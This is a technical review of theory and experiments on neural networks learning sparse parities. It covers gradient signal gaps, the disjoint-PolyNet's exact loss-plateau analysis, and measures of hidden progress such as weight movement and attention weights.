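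**Initial weights.** Random signs are convenient because they give majority's exact coefficients, but most networks start from uniform or Gaussian weights, for which no such formula is available. Barak and colleagues calculated the gaps for n = 15 by brute force and found them comparable to majority's with non-negligible probability. Their measure was somewhat lenient because it compared the largest relevant gradient with the largest irrelevant one, so a positive value guarantees that the gradient reveals one relevant position, not all k. A proof would need lower bounds on the coefficients of order k − 1, which mathematicians understand much less well than upper bounds.

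Starting with most weights at zero can widen the gap. Edelman and colleagues call a neuron lucky if its s nonzero weights include the whole support. Such a neuron computes a majority of s bits, so s replaces n in the formula and the neuron needs fewer examples.

For large supports, sign initialisation is a special case. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that when a ReLU neuron's weights are Gaussian, the average squared coefficient of its threshold function for a set T of two or more positions is below $6e^{-|T|/4}$. Majority, by contrast, can have a coefficient of around $|T|^{-1/2}$ when T contains every bit. They then show that gradient descent with Gaussian noise, the correlation loss and Gaussian initial weights makes almost no progress on a large parity unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the width,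 is exponential in the size of the support.

In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) find the same contrast for parities of all or nearly all the bits. With random signs as initial weights, a two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD with any batch size learns the parity of all n bits in polynomial time. This still works if Gaussian noise with standard deviation at most of order 1/n is added to the initial weights. But with purely Gaussian initial weights, noisy gradient descent does no better than random guessing after polynomially many steps.

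Neither result rules out a useful gap for sparse parities. A squared coefficient of a 0/1 threshold function cannot exceed 1/4, so Shoshani and Shamir's bound rules nothing out unless T has at least 13 members. Networks with uniform and Gaussian weights learned the much smaller parities in Barak and colleagues' main experiments.

### Sign updates and the query bound

The convergence theorem of Barak and colleagues uses about $n^{k+1}$ examples in total, well above the $n^{k-1}$ expected from the gap. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, by Kou, Chen and colleagues, shows that a modified form of SGD needs only $n^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for odd and even $k$ up to about $\sqrt{n}$.

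The network has two layers, with activation $z^k$ and no biases. All weights start as random signs, and the second layer stays fixed. The algorithm replaces each first-layer gradient entry with +1, 0 or -1. It uses 0 when the entry's magnitude is below a threshold, which removes the sampling noise at irrelevant positions before it can accumulate. It also applies weight decay at every step.

With the population gradient, each irrelevant weight follows the rule

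$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, w_j$$

where η is the learning rate. It therefore decays exponentially. The rule for a relevant weight has an extra term:

$$w_j \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, w_j + \eta\, s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the thresholded sign of the product of the neuron's second-layer weight and its other k − 1 relevant weights. In about half the neurons, the second-layer weight initially has the same sign as the product of all k relevant weights, so $s_j$ equals $w_j$, the two terms balance, and the relevant weights keep their initial values. In the other half, the extra term has the opposite sign, and the relevant weights shrink faster than the irrelevant ones.

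For k = 3 and η = 0.1, one step leaves the relevant weights of a useful neuron at magnitude 1 and reduces its irrelevant weights to 0.9. In the other neurons, the relevant weights fall to 0.8. After 50 steps, the irrelevant weights fall to about 0.005. By then, the useful neurons depend almost entirely on the relevant bits, and together they compute the parity if the network is wide enough to include all $2^k$ sign patterns in roughly equal numbers.

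Kou and colleagues prove that with a batch size of order $n^{k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors, the thresholded signs match those of the population gradient at every step with high probability. Training then takes about k log n steps with a constant learning rate. Their small experiments with 8, 16 and 20 bits for k = 2, 3 and 4 reached average accuracies of 99.7%, 97.8% and 96.9%. The weights they tracked in individual neurons largely followed the predicted paths.

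In this process, the relevant weights in a useful neuron stay fixed and come to dominate because the other weights decay. A measure such as the largest change in any weight since initialisation would still rise steadily. Such a rise is consistent with hidden progress but does not by itself show that the network is amplifying the relevant weights.

### Small batches and ordinary initial weights

The proof by Kou and colleagues also relies on large batches. Small batches might achieve the same result, because if the weights barely moved, the gradients from many small batches would add up to the gradient of one large batch. For n = 51 and k = 4, the 869,000 examples in the table would take about 27,000 steps with batches of 32.

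But the weights move, and each new gradient depends on their current values. Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift makes convergence times grow faster than expected at large n. Drift is not always harmful, since the Fourier gap grew during training in one of their experiments. Their only convergence proof that allows any batch size, including a single example, is for a simplified network that avoids the question of Fourier gaps.

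The case k = 2 (XOR) has the most complete theory. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves that minibatch SGD learns it from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Both layers of the ReLU network train together with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. In the first phase, the weights are small and many neurons develop almost independently. Only a small fraction of them need to learn the relevant bits, because their second-layer weights grow along with their first-layer weights and amplify their contribution. In the second phase, SGD maintains and balances what these neurons have learned. This is much closer to normal training than one huge step followed by a frozen layer. However, the comparison table of Kou and colleagues lists the number of steps as only polylogarithmic in n, so a typical batch still has close to n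 examples.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends parts of this theory by analysing online minibatch SGD on a ReLU network for k = 2, with an added misleading feature. Each neuron's weights start in a random direction with a fixed length, so the analysis does not depend on sign initialisation. Kou and colleagues describe an earlier proof that uses batches of one example for about $n^{k-1}$ steps, but it assumes that the inputs are Gaussian instead of bits and that the two layers are trained separately.

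*The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) changes the data so that each input is a randomly altered copy of the one before. Successive examples then provide information that independent examples do not. For any fixed k, a two-layer ReLU network with about n neurons and batches of order n can learn any k-bit parity in about n steps, using an algorithm designed for such data, so the exponent of n no longer grows with k.

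The same paper gives a reason to think that large-batch results may not extend to small batches. It proves a lower bound for large-batch SGD with a standard loss on this kind of data. But in an experiment with n = 50 and k = 5, a four-layer network trained with the square loss on one example at a time learned the parity. The lower bound does not apply at that batch size, and the paper suggests that small-batch training may behave qualitatively differently. For sparse parities on independent random bits with k of 3 or more, none of these proofs covers training that combines ordinary initial weights with small batches, where most of the long plateaus occur.

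## Why does accuracy stay flat while the weights improve?

A weak learning signal explains why training on parities is slow, but not why accuracy barely moves for most of that time and then rises fast. Barak and colleagues explain the plateau for a simplified network, the *disjoint-PolyNet*, whose training they can solve exactly. Its accuracy stays flat for a while even though its relevant weights grow smoothly from the start.

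### A network with an exact solution

The disjoint-PolyNet divides the n input bits into k blocks of equal length m, computes one weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \langle w_i, x_{(i)} \rangle$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the i-th block of bits and $w_i$ is the list of weights on it. The task also changes so that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. With three blocks of 100 bits, this only reduces the number of possible supports to a million, from about 4.5 million if the three relevant bits could be anywhere among the 300.

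Let $v_i$ be the weight on the relevant bit in block i. The label is the product of the relevant bits and the blocks are independent, so the average of label times output splits into one average per block. In block i, the relevant bit times the weighted sum averages to $v_i$, because the other bits are independent coin flips. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] = v_1 v_2 \cdots v_k$$

The correlation loss is the negative of this product. The irrelevant weights don't appear in it, so their population gradient is exactly zero, and the analysis doesn't require estimating a Fourier gap.

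*Gradient flow* is an idealised form of training that follows the population gradient in infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \prod_{j \neq i} v_j$$

If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to one another and share a single value v, which obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}$$

For k = 3 the rate is $v^2$. Dividing both sides by $v^2$ shows that 1/v falls at a constant rate of 1. Since 1/v starts at 1,

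$$v = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The weight becomes infinite at t = 1, which serves as the moment of convergence in this model. The time left is 1 − t, and that is exactly 1/v. The relevant weight is therefore a perfect clock: anyone who knows v knows how much training remains. For any k of 3 or more, the time left is

$$\frac{1}{(k-2)\,v^{k-2}}$$

Each doubling of v takes half as long as the one before when k = 3, and a quarter as long when k = 4. When k = 2, the weight grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, so the formula doesn't apply.

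### Half the time gone, and 50.2% accuracy

Suppose k = 3 and each block has 100 bits. Halfway through training, at t = 0.5, v has doubled from 1 to 2, and the average of label times output has risen from 1 to $2^3 = 8$.

The signal of 8 is small compared with the variation in the output. Each block sum contains one term of ±2 and 99 irrelevant terms of ±1, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{4 + 99}$, or about 10. The product of three such sums has a standard deviation of $103^{3/2}$, or about 1,045. The signal therefore has almost no effect on the sign of the output, which is typically hundreds away from zero.

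The error formula in the appendix of Barak and colleagues gives the exact accuracy. Call a block sum correct if its sign matches the block's relevant bit (the relevant weights are positive here). It is wrong only when the irrelevant bits outvote the relevant one. If $U_i$ is the irrelevant part of the sum in block i, then, leaving aside ties,

$$\text{error} = \frac12 - \frac12 \prod_{i=1}^{k} P\big(|U_i| \le v_i\big)$$

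A sum of 99 terms of ±1 is always odd, so $|U_i| \le 2$ means that $U_i$ is 1 or -1. This has probability 0.159, and the cube of that is 0.0040, so the error is 49.8% and the accuracy is 50.2%. On a test batch of 8,192 strings, the size that Barak and colleagues used to check for success, the sampling error is about 0.55 percentage points, so an experimenter could not tell this network from one that guesses.

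The table applies the same formula at later times.

| Time | v | Time left | Each block sum correct | Accuracy | Correlation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 50.2% | -8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 65.6% | 51.5% | -64 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 84.3% | 66.1% | -1,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 97.8% | 93.7% | -8,000 |
| 0.967 | 30 | 0.033 | 99.9% | 99.6% | -27,000 |

Most of the rise in accuracy happens in the last quarter of the run, partly because v grows faster as it gets larger and partly because the network has to combine all three blocks, which multiplies their small advantages together. Halfway through the run, each block sum is right 58% of the time and wrong 42%, a margin of 16 percentage points. Multiplying three margins of 0.16 gives only 0.004, whereas a network with one block would already have 58% accuracy.

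In this example, accuracy is constant for most of the run. $U_i$ is always odd, so accuracy can change only when v passes an odd number. It therefore stays at 50.2% from just after the start until v reaches 3, at t = 2/3. If the irrelevant weights varied in size, accuracy would change more smoothly.

### The plateau theorem

Barak and colleagues prove that a plateau of this kind takes up nearly all of the training time when the blocks are long. Let T(e) be the time at which the error falls to e. For k of at least 3,

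$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \;\geq\; 1 - O\big(m^{1-k/2}\big)$$

So the share of the time spent with error below 49% shrinks at least as fast as $m^{1-k/2}$. In the main text's version of this result, all weights start at 1. In the full version, they are drawn from a standard Gaussian, and any fixed level below 50% can replace 49%. The full version holds with high probability if the product of the initial relevant weights is positive, which happens half the time.

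The plateau lasts nearly all of the run in the limit of long blocks, but for k = 3 its share of the run approaches that limit slowly. With blocks of 100 bits, the error drops below 49% when v reaches 3, so the plateau lasts two-thirds of the run. With blocks of 10,000 bits, v has to reach about 35, and the plateau lasts about 97% of the run. Increasing k has a stronger effect. With k = 4, the plateau lasts 96% of the run even with blocks of 100 bits.

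The condition on the signs matters because the product of the relevant weights always increases under gradient flow. If the product starts negative, it must first rise to zero, so the relevant weights shrink before they grow. With Gaussian initial weights, the weight with the smallest magnitude reaches zero first and changes sign, after which the product is positive and growth begins. If the weights start at +1 or -1 with a negative product, they all have the same magnitude and shrink together. For k = 3 that magnitude is 1/(1 + t), which approaches zero but never reaches it, so exact gradient flow never solves the task.

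### Unequal weights and noisy steps

When the relevant weights differ in size, their squares all grow by the same amount, but a single weight no longer determines the time left. For example, with k = 3, the relevant weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) share the same first weight, but integrating the growth equation gives a time left of 1 for the first set and about 0.60 for the second.

Barak and colleagues bound the time left using averages of the squared relevant weights. For k = 3, this time lies between $1/\sqrt{a}$ and $1/\sqrt{g}$, where a and g are the arithmetic and geometric means of the squares. For weights (1, 2, 2), the bounds are 0.58 and 0.63. An observer can therefore forecast convergence closely, but only if they know the support and read all the relevant weights.

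Real training also uses random batches, which randomly shift the irrelevant weights. Barak and colleagues prove that SGD with any batch size, even a single example, still brings the error below ε in about $m^{2k-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This again requires favourable initial signs, as well as a learning rate that adapts to the size of the weights. The proof keeps the learning rate small enough that the accumulated noise in any weight never exceeds 1/2. Irrelevant weights that start at ±1 therefore never exceed 3/2 in magnitude, while the relevant weights keep their signs and grow until they dominate their blocks.

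The guarantee is very loose. For k = 3 and blocks of 100 bits, the main factor in the detailed bound is $298^5$, or more than two trillion steps. The guarantee shows that small batches can't stop this network from learning, but it only bounds the time from above, so it doesn't establish that v remains an accurate clock under noise.

### Does the same growth occur in other networks?

The growth equation depends on a signal passing through a product of several small numbers, which can also happen in networks that aren't learning parity. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study deep networks with smooth activations in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε. In the simplest version of their model, each small weight w grows at a rate proportional to $w^{r-1}$. They prove that the time before learning becomes visible is proportional to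 log(1/ε) for r = 2 and to $\epsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for r of 3 or more.

They also tested the law on networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted one constant at the smallest initial scale, and the law with that constant closely predicted the waiting times at the other scales. The disjoint-PolyNet follows the same law, with k in place of r. Halving its initial relevant weights doubles the training time for k = 3 and quadruples it for k = 4.

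This theorem does not cover parities, because it assumes that the label correlates with the individual inputs, and for a parity of two or more bits that correlation is zero. It supports the disjoint-PolyNet explanation of plateaus in general, but it isn't evidence about ordinary networks trained on parities.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) applies a similar multiplicative model to learning several sparse parities at once and compares its learning curves with a neural network's. Both begin to learn each parity at similar times, but the network takes longer to finish. The network needs several neurons to compute a parity, and they learn at different rates. Its curve is therefore a sum of several S-shaped curves, with a long tail from the slowest neurons. A model with one weight per relevant bit can thus predict roughly when the drop starts but make it too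 sharp.

### What is hidden depends on the metric

Barak and colleagues call their theorem a "loss plateau", but it bounds the error, not the loss. The correlation loss, which training minimises in the same model, has no plateau and shows progress that accuracy does not show. It equals $-v^3$ when k = 3, so it falls throughout training, from -1 at the start to -8 at half time.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by a co-author of the parity paper, explains this with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. The post adds that such a curve is steeper when the task requires succeeding at several things at once, as with the three blocks here.

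A better choice of metric does not always remove the plateau, because an experimenter has to estimate the correlation loss from a limited number of examples. At half time the true loss is -8, but the output has a standard deviation of about 1,045, so reducing the sampling error to 8 takes about 17,000 examples. At the start, when the true loss is -1, reducing the error to 1 takes about a million. A plot of the loss on batches of 32 would show only noise.

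The scale of the plot can also hide progress. Dividing every weight by 10 gives outputs with a typical size of about 1, closer to those of an ordinary network. The correlation then rises eightfold, from 0.001 at the start to 0.008 at half time, but the curve would look flat on an axis from 0 to 1.

Other smooth metrics require knowledge that the learner doesn't have. The share of correct block sums rises gradually in the table, but computing it requires already knowing the answer to the problem, which is the relevant bit in each block. The blog post similarly argues that not every sudden ability in language models is an artefact of measurement, because people often can't break a task into smoothly improving parts until someone has solved it.

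### Wide networks without a plateau

The wide two-layer networks with activation $z^k$ learn without a plateau, so their progress is visible in their accuracy. Barak and colleagues describe the early decline in the networks' error as roughly linear.

This exception arises even though the underlying growth law is the same. Before the sign step in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, each neuron's population gradient matches the disjoint-PolyNet's, apart from a constant factor of k! and the sign of the second-layer weight. Under plain gradient flow, the relevant weights of each neuron with favourable signs would therefore grow slowly at first and then explosively.

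The difference may lie in how the neurons' outputs add up. Training pushes every neuron's contribution towards the correct label, so the sum of the useful parts of r neurons grows in proportion to r. The irrelevant parts have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{r}$. A network of width 1,000 would then have a signal ten times as large, relative to its noise, as a network of width 10, and its accuracy could rise while the weights had hardly changed. Large batches would help by keeping sampling noise out of the irrelevant weights. This cancellation doesn't occur in the disjoint-PolyNet because it has only one product.

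This can't be the full explanation, because the same cancellation should help wide ReLU networks, which do have plateaus. Still, the exception shows that gradient descent can learn a parity without a long plateau in accuracy.

### A plateau need not be a trap

The disjoint-PolyNet's loss keeps falling during the plateau, so the network is not stuck in a *local minimum*, though a flat training curve can suggest that it is. A local minimum is a point where no small change in the weights lowers the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning can be hard even in a family of models where bad local minima are largely absent.

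*Tree tensor networks* combine separate parts of the input step by step along the branches of a tree. Each node's output is linear in each of its inputs separately, as a product is. These networks can represent the parity of any subset of the n input bits, so the statistical query bound applies to them, and no method that relies only on average gradients can learn all such parities in a number of steps polynomial in n.

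Furman and colleagues prove that, for any target the model can represent, every local minimum of the average squared loss is a global minimum, provided that the weights have the smallest possible norm for the function they compute. If the weights have this property at the start of training, gradient flow preserves it. Even without it, every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. They verified the theorem about local minima with the proof assistant Lean.

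They suggest that the difficulty comes instead from very flat *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Their example is the parity of all n bits, at a point where every entry of every node equals 1/2. Within a small distance d of that point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times $d^{n/2+1}$. With 16 bits and d = 0.1, this limit is a billionth of the constant.

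The disjoint-PolyNet has a milder version of this. When its relevant weights all have the same small magnitude v, the correlation loss differs from zero by only $v^k$, so the surface is flatter for larger k. Relevant weights that start at ±1 with unfavourable signs drift towards zero. They stay there only because their magnitudes are exactly equal, and any small difference lets one cross zero and the rest grow.

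Furman and colleagues prove that the flat saddle exists, but not that training passes near it. Their example also uses a parity of all the bits, whereas a sparse parity depends on only a few. Their result therefore doesn't identify the cause of the plateaus in ordinary networks. But it removes one reason for pessimism about those plateaus, because a problem can be hard for gradient descent even when a downhill route always exists.

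## What has been seen inside the network before the drop?

In the disjoint-PolyNet, the relevant weights grow smoothly while accuracy stays flat. Ordinary networks have no exact solution, so Barak and colleagues trained them online and plotted the Fourier gap, the individual relevant weights, and the *weight movement* (the largest change in any single weight since initialisation). All three change during the plateau. They differ in what an experimenter has to know or calculate, and the evidence for each comes from only a few training runs.

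### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues tracked the gap between relevant and irrelevant gradients by recomputing the population gradient throughout training, averaging over all $2^n$ inputs. This works only on small problems, since there are 32,768 inputs for n = 15 but about $10^{15}$ for n = 50. They tracked a single neuron with a sine activation in ten runs. In every run, the gap was positive at the start, though somewhat smaller than the gap for the majority function, and it grew during training.

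They again used the lenient version of the gap, which compares only the largest relevant gradient with the largest irrelevant one. Suppose the relevant gradients are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, and the largest irrelevant gradient is 0.02. The measured gap is 0.03, but only one relevant gradient is larger than 0.02. Under the strict definition, which uses the smallest relevant gradient, there is no gap.

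Barak and colleagues say that none of their theory captures the growth. For a single sine neuron, however, a short calculation accounts for much of it. Let the output be $f(x) = \sin(w \cdot x + \varphi)$, with φ chosen so that the neuron can represent the parity. The bits are independent, so the average of label times output splits into one factor per bit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] = \prod_{i \in S} \sin w_i \prod_{j \notin S} \cos w_j$$

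A sine is always between -1 and 1, so the average hinge loss is exactly 1 minus this product. The gradient at each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the sines of the other relevant weights. The relevant weights therefore speed up one another's growth when they are small and the product is positive, as in the disjoint-PolyNet. The irrelevant weights shrink because a cosine is largest at zero.

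The formula also shows when the lenient definition is harmless. The gradient at a relevant weight $w_i$ is $1/|\tan w_i \tan w_j|$ times as large as the gradient at an irrelevant weight $w_j$. If every weight is nonzero and smaller than π/4 in magnitude, this ratio is above 1 for every pair, so the largest gradients are at the relevant positions.

The table applies the formula to n = 50 and k = 3. For simplicity, all three relevant weights are equal and the irrelevant weights stay at 0.1.

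| Relevant weights | Average hinge loss | Fourier gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.994 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.953 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.708 | 0.254 |
| 1.2 | 0.360 | 0.185 |

As the relevant weights rise from 0.1 to 0.4, the gap grows about fourteenfold while the loss falls by less than 5%. On a batch of 32 examples the loss has a sampling error of about 0.1, which would hide that fall.

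The gap shrinks again near the end because the gradient vanishes at the solution, where the relevant weights equal π/2. A gap of 0.185 can therefore occur before or after the peak, so the gap alone doesn't show how far a run has progressed. The calculation assumes exact gradients and a sine neuron, so it doesn't explain how the gap develops in a ReLU network trained on small batches.

### The relevant weights

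Plotting the weights themselves is more direct. Barak and colleagues did this for a single sine neuron and for a two-layer network of width 10, using several batch sizes. Each plot shows only one run, so it can't show how much the curves vary between runs. They always used random seed 0 for such plots, which makes it less likely that they picked the best-looking run.

The relevant weights gradually separate from the others. According to Barak and colleagues, progress becomes visible in the loss only once the relevant weights are larger than all the irrelevant ones.

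This crossing happens before the drop. In the table above, the relevant weights are already twice as large as the irrelevant ones when the loss is still 0.994. The disjoint-PolyNet's relevant weights were also the largest almost from the start of its plateau. The loss can stay high after the crossing because it depends on the combined effect of all the irrelevant weights, not only on the largest of them.

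These plots are harder to read for wider networks because the neurons learn at different times and there is no single set of k weights to follow. An average over all the neurons could rise smoothly even if each neuron changed abruptly.

Progress can also happen without the relevant weights growing. In the useful neurons of the sign-based algorithm from *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, only the irrelevant weights change, so a plot of the relevant weights alone would be flat. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights is safer to track because it would rise whether the relevant weights grow or the irrelevant ones shrink.

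### Weight movement

The weight movement at step t is

$$\rho_t = \lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty$$

For the two-layer network, Barak and colleagues take the maximum over the whole first layer. Unlike a plot of the relevant weights, this maximum can be computed without knowing which positions matter.

Their argument for it starts from the fact that, under plain SGD with a constant learning rate, the total change in a weight is proportional to the sum of its past gradients. If the weights have not moved far, those gradients are all noisy estimates of the same initial gradient. Each weight then behaves like a biased random walk. At every step it moves by a fixed drift b, which is large only at relevant positions, plus random noise of standard deviation σ.

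After t steps, the drift has moved a relevant weight by about tb. The noise partly cancels, so it contributes only about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. The largest of n such noise terms is about $\sigma\sqrt{2t \log n}$, where log is the natural logarithm. The drift exceeds it when

$$tb > \sigma\sqrt{2t \log n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t > 2 \log n \left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

With 50 weights and noise ten times as large as the drift, this takes about 780 steps. If the noise is a hundred times as large as the drift, it takes about 78,000.

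Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples, because $\sigma^2$ is inversely proportional to the batch size. For a ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1, n = 51 and k = 4, the drift per unit of learning rate is 0.00115 and the noise on a single example is about 0.71. The drift becomes visible after about three million examples, or roughly 94,000 steps with batches of 32. This estimate is based on the initial gradient, so it would be too high if the signal grows during training.

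The maximum reveals the drift sooner than the more familiar 2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The 2-norm adds up the noise from every weight, so the drift exceeds the noise only after about $(n/k)(\sigma/b)^2$ steps. For k = 3 and n = 1,000, the factor in front of $(\sigma/b)^2$ is 333 for the 2-norm and 14 for the maximum. Widening the network from one neuron with 50 inputs to ten such neurons multiplies the number of weights by ten, but multiplies the waiting time for the maximum by only about 1.6.

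An unbiased random walk also drifts away from its starting point, so growing weight movement is weak evidence of learning by itself. Barak and colleagues therefore compared weight movement on the parity task with that on random labels. Random labels contain no information about any input bit, so only noise should move the weights. They report that the two curves are clearly distinguishable even while the loss and accuracy show no progress.

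The curve's shape, as well as its height, should help distinguish noise from signal. If training takes four times as long, noise alone should double the weight movement, while a constant drift should quadruple it. A signal that grows during training should increase the movement more than fourfold.

This is the paper's best evidence for a measure that works without the answer, but the comparison is visual, with no threshold for deciding that a signal is present and no false-alarm rate. Barak and colleagues say they did not try to characterise how the weight movement changes over time and leave a more quantitative study to future work.

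The measure can also fail to reflect real progress. In the sign-based algorithm, it ends up close to 1 because the irrelevant weights decay. With random labels, no gradient would reliably pass the algorithm's threshold, so every weight would decay and the measure would also end up close to 1.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) report a negative result from adapting these measures to a related task. Their network receives two numbers between 0 and 47 and must determine whether both are odd or both are even. It trains repeatedly on one fixed dataset, which it fits long before it generalises.

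In four runs that showed clear grokking, the distance of the weights from initialisation levelled off early and then hardly changed. Lin and Wang also measured how much of the last hidden layer's activity followed the correct rule. That share stayed near zero throughout the plateau and rose only at about the time test loss fell.

Lin and Wang used the 2-norm, but batch noise can't explain their result because every step used the whole training set. Weight decay is a more likely reason. With their settings, each step removes 0.5% of every weight, so less than 1% of the initial weights remains after 1,000 steps, and the plateaus they selected lasted at least 5,000. Once the initial weights have decayed, the distance from them depends mainly on the overall size of the current weights, which stayed within about 4% of its starting value on the plateau. The distance therefore could change little,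 whatever the network was learning. The result shows that weight movement can fail as a progress measure under common training settings, but it doesn't contradict the online experiments.

### Later measures for parity

Newer work has mostly looked at other quantities instead of repeating these measurements. Singh and colleagues tracked effective width, their measure of how varied the neurons' outputs are. They estimated it for k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11 by writing each neuron's output as a combination of all $2^n$ parities. This doesn't require knowing the support, but there are already 2,048 parities at n = 11. The method also gives only an upper bound, so a high value may reflect a loose estimate rather than more varied outputs.

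Effective width at a given moment was an unreliable sign of progress. It depended strongly on the scale of the initial weights, and in some successful runs it rose little or not at all before the network solved the task. Its running total over all steps so far was more closely related to accuracy and less sensitive to the initial scale. But a running total can only go up, so its rise alone doesn't show that the network is learning anything. The total needed to solve the task is more informative, because it grew roughly as $n^2$, as the theory predicts for k = 3.

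Transformers offer a simpler quantity to watch, the *attention weight*, which is the share of its attention that one part of the network, called a head, gives to an input position. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, study k = 2 in a network with two heads, whose output is minus the product of two attention-weighted sums of the bits. They prove that one step on the population gradient, with a suitable learning rate, makes each head focus on a different relevant bit. In their experiments with finite samples, the attention weights also gave useful information about the relevant bits early in training.

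The product in the output can hide this progress, as in the disjoint-PolyNet. With 50 bits, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each position 0.02. If each head raises the share of its own relevant bit tenfold, to 0.2, the average of label times output is still only about 0.04. An observer could see these attention peaks without knowing the support. However, this network is unusually well suited to the task, since the multiplication is built in and it only has to find two positions.

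*Learning through Internalization* (2026) shows attention gradually concentrating on the relevant bits in a harder case, with n = 20 and k = 9. But the network first learns with the intermediate steps of the calculation written out, and training removes these steps one at a time, each only after the loss has fallen far enough. Progress is therefore visible in the loss throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens during a long plateau.

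*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) links the neurons' average alignment with the target parity to the eigenvalues of the network's *kernel*, a table of how similarly the neurons respond to each pair of inputs. When the alignment rises above zero, one eigenvalue separates from the rest, which means that many neurons have come to share one pattern of responses. Measuring the alignment requires knowing the support, but an experimenter can calculate the eigenvalues from the neurons' outputs alone. The separation would be a useful warning if it came well before the drop, but its link to the alignment doesn't establish that it does.

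Other measures require the labels but not the support. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these to a (40, 3) parity, but in a grokking experiment with a fixed dataset.

### Which measures could warn of a drop?

The table compares the measures by what an experimenter needs in order to use them.

| Measure | Requires the support? | Computation | Tested on |
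|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier gap | Yes | All $2^n$ inputs for an exact value | One sine neuron, ten runs |
| Relevant weights | Yes | Almost none | One sine neuron and a width-10 network, single runs |
| Weight movement | No | Almost none, plus a run on random labels | One sine neuron and a width-10 network, single runs |
| Effective width | No | All $2^n$ parities | Two-layer networks with up to 11 bits |
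| Attention weights | No | Almost none | A two-head Transformer with k = 2 |

An experimenter can partly avoid the exponential computation needed to find the Fourier gap. For a sine neuron, the product formula gives the gap directly from the weights. For other networks, the experimenter can estimate the population gradient from a large sample, but the sample must be about as large as the one needed to identify the support.

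The need to know the support is a more basic limitation. Barak and colleagues chose the support themselves, so they knew which weights to plot. If the answer were unknown, an experimenter could wait until the network had solved the task, read the support from the trained weights, and then examine copies of the network saved during the plateau. This could explain how the run succeeded, but it could not predict the drop, because the experimenter would not know which weights to examine until afterwards.

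Trying every possible support doesn't solve the problem. A (50, 3) parity has 19,600 candidates, and the highest score among so many is likely to be large even if all of them are noise. Testing them all is also a search for the answer, which is the network's task. Weight movement is measured at single positions instead of whole candidate sets, so it only needs to be compared with the largest of 50 noisy values per neuron.

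Even so, weight movement may become detectable only at about the time an observer can work out the answer. It stands out from noise once the drift at a relevant position exceeds the largest noise term, and by then the gradients contain nearly enough information to identify the support. If the drifts at the relevant positions are similar in size, the three weights that have moved furthest will soon be the right ones. An observer can check that guess on 20 fresh examples, a test that a wrong guess passes only about once in a million times. The observer may therefore identify the support long before the drop, since the network still has to grow those weights until they outweigh all the others.

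This shortcut depends on each first-layer weight belonging to one input bit, as it does in the parity task. On a task without such a simple correspondence, weight movement might still show that the network is learning something, but not what it is learning. The observer would also need a comparison run on random labels that lasts as long as the plateau, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

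## Is there hidden progress when the network memorises its training set first?

Hidden progress is harder to establish when a network trains repeatedly on one fixed set of examples. In online training every batch is new, so the training loss and the test loss measure the same thing, and both stay flat on the plateau. In fixed-dataset training, the training loss falls early as the network fits its examples, and only the test error plateaus. The weights change a lot during this time, but much of that change may be unrelated to the support. A useful measure therefore has to distinguish learning the rule from memorising examples.

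### How much data leads to grokking

Barak and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 100 on fixed datasets of different sizes, using the hinge loss, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1. Training and test error were almost the same when the dataset was large, and the network never found the correct solution when it was very small. The network grokked on datasets of intermediate size, meaning that it memorised the training set first and generalised much later. The plateau before generalisation can last so long that *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses sparse parity to test an optimiser designed to shorten it.

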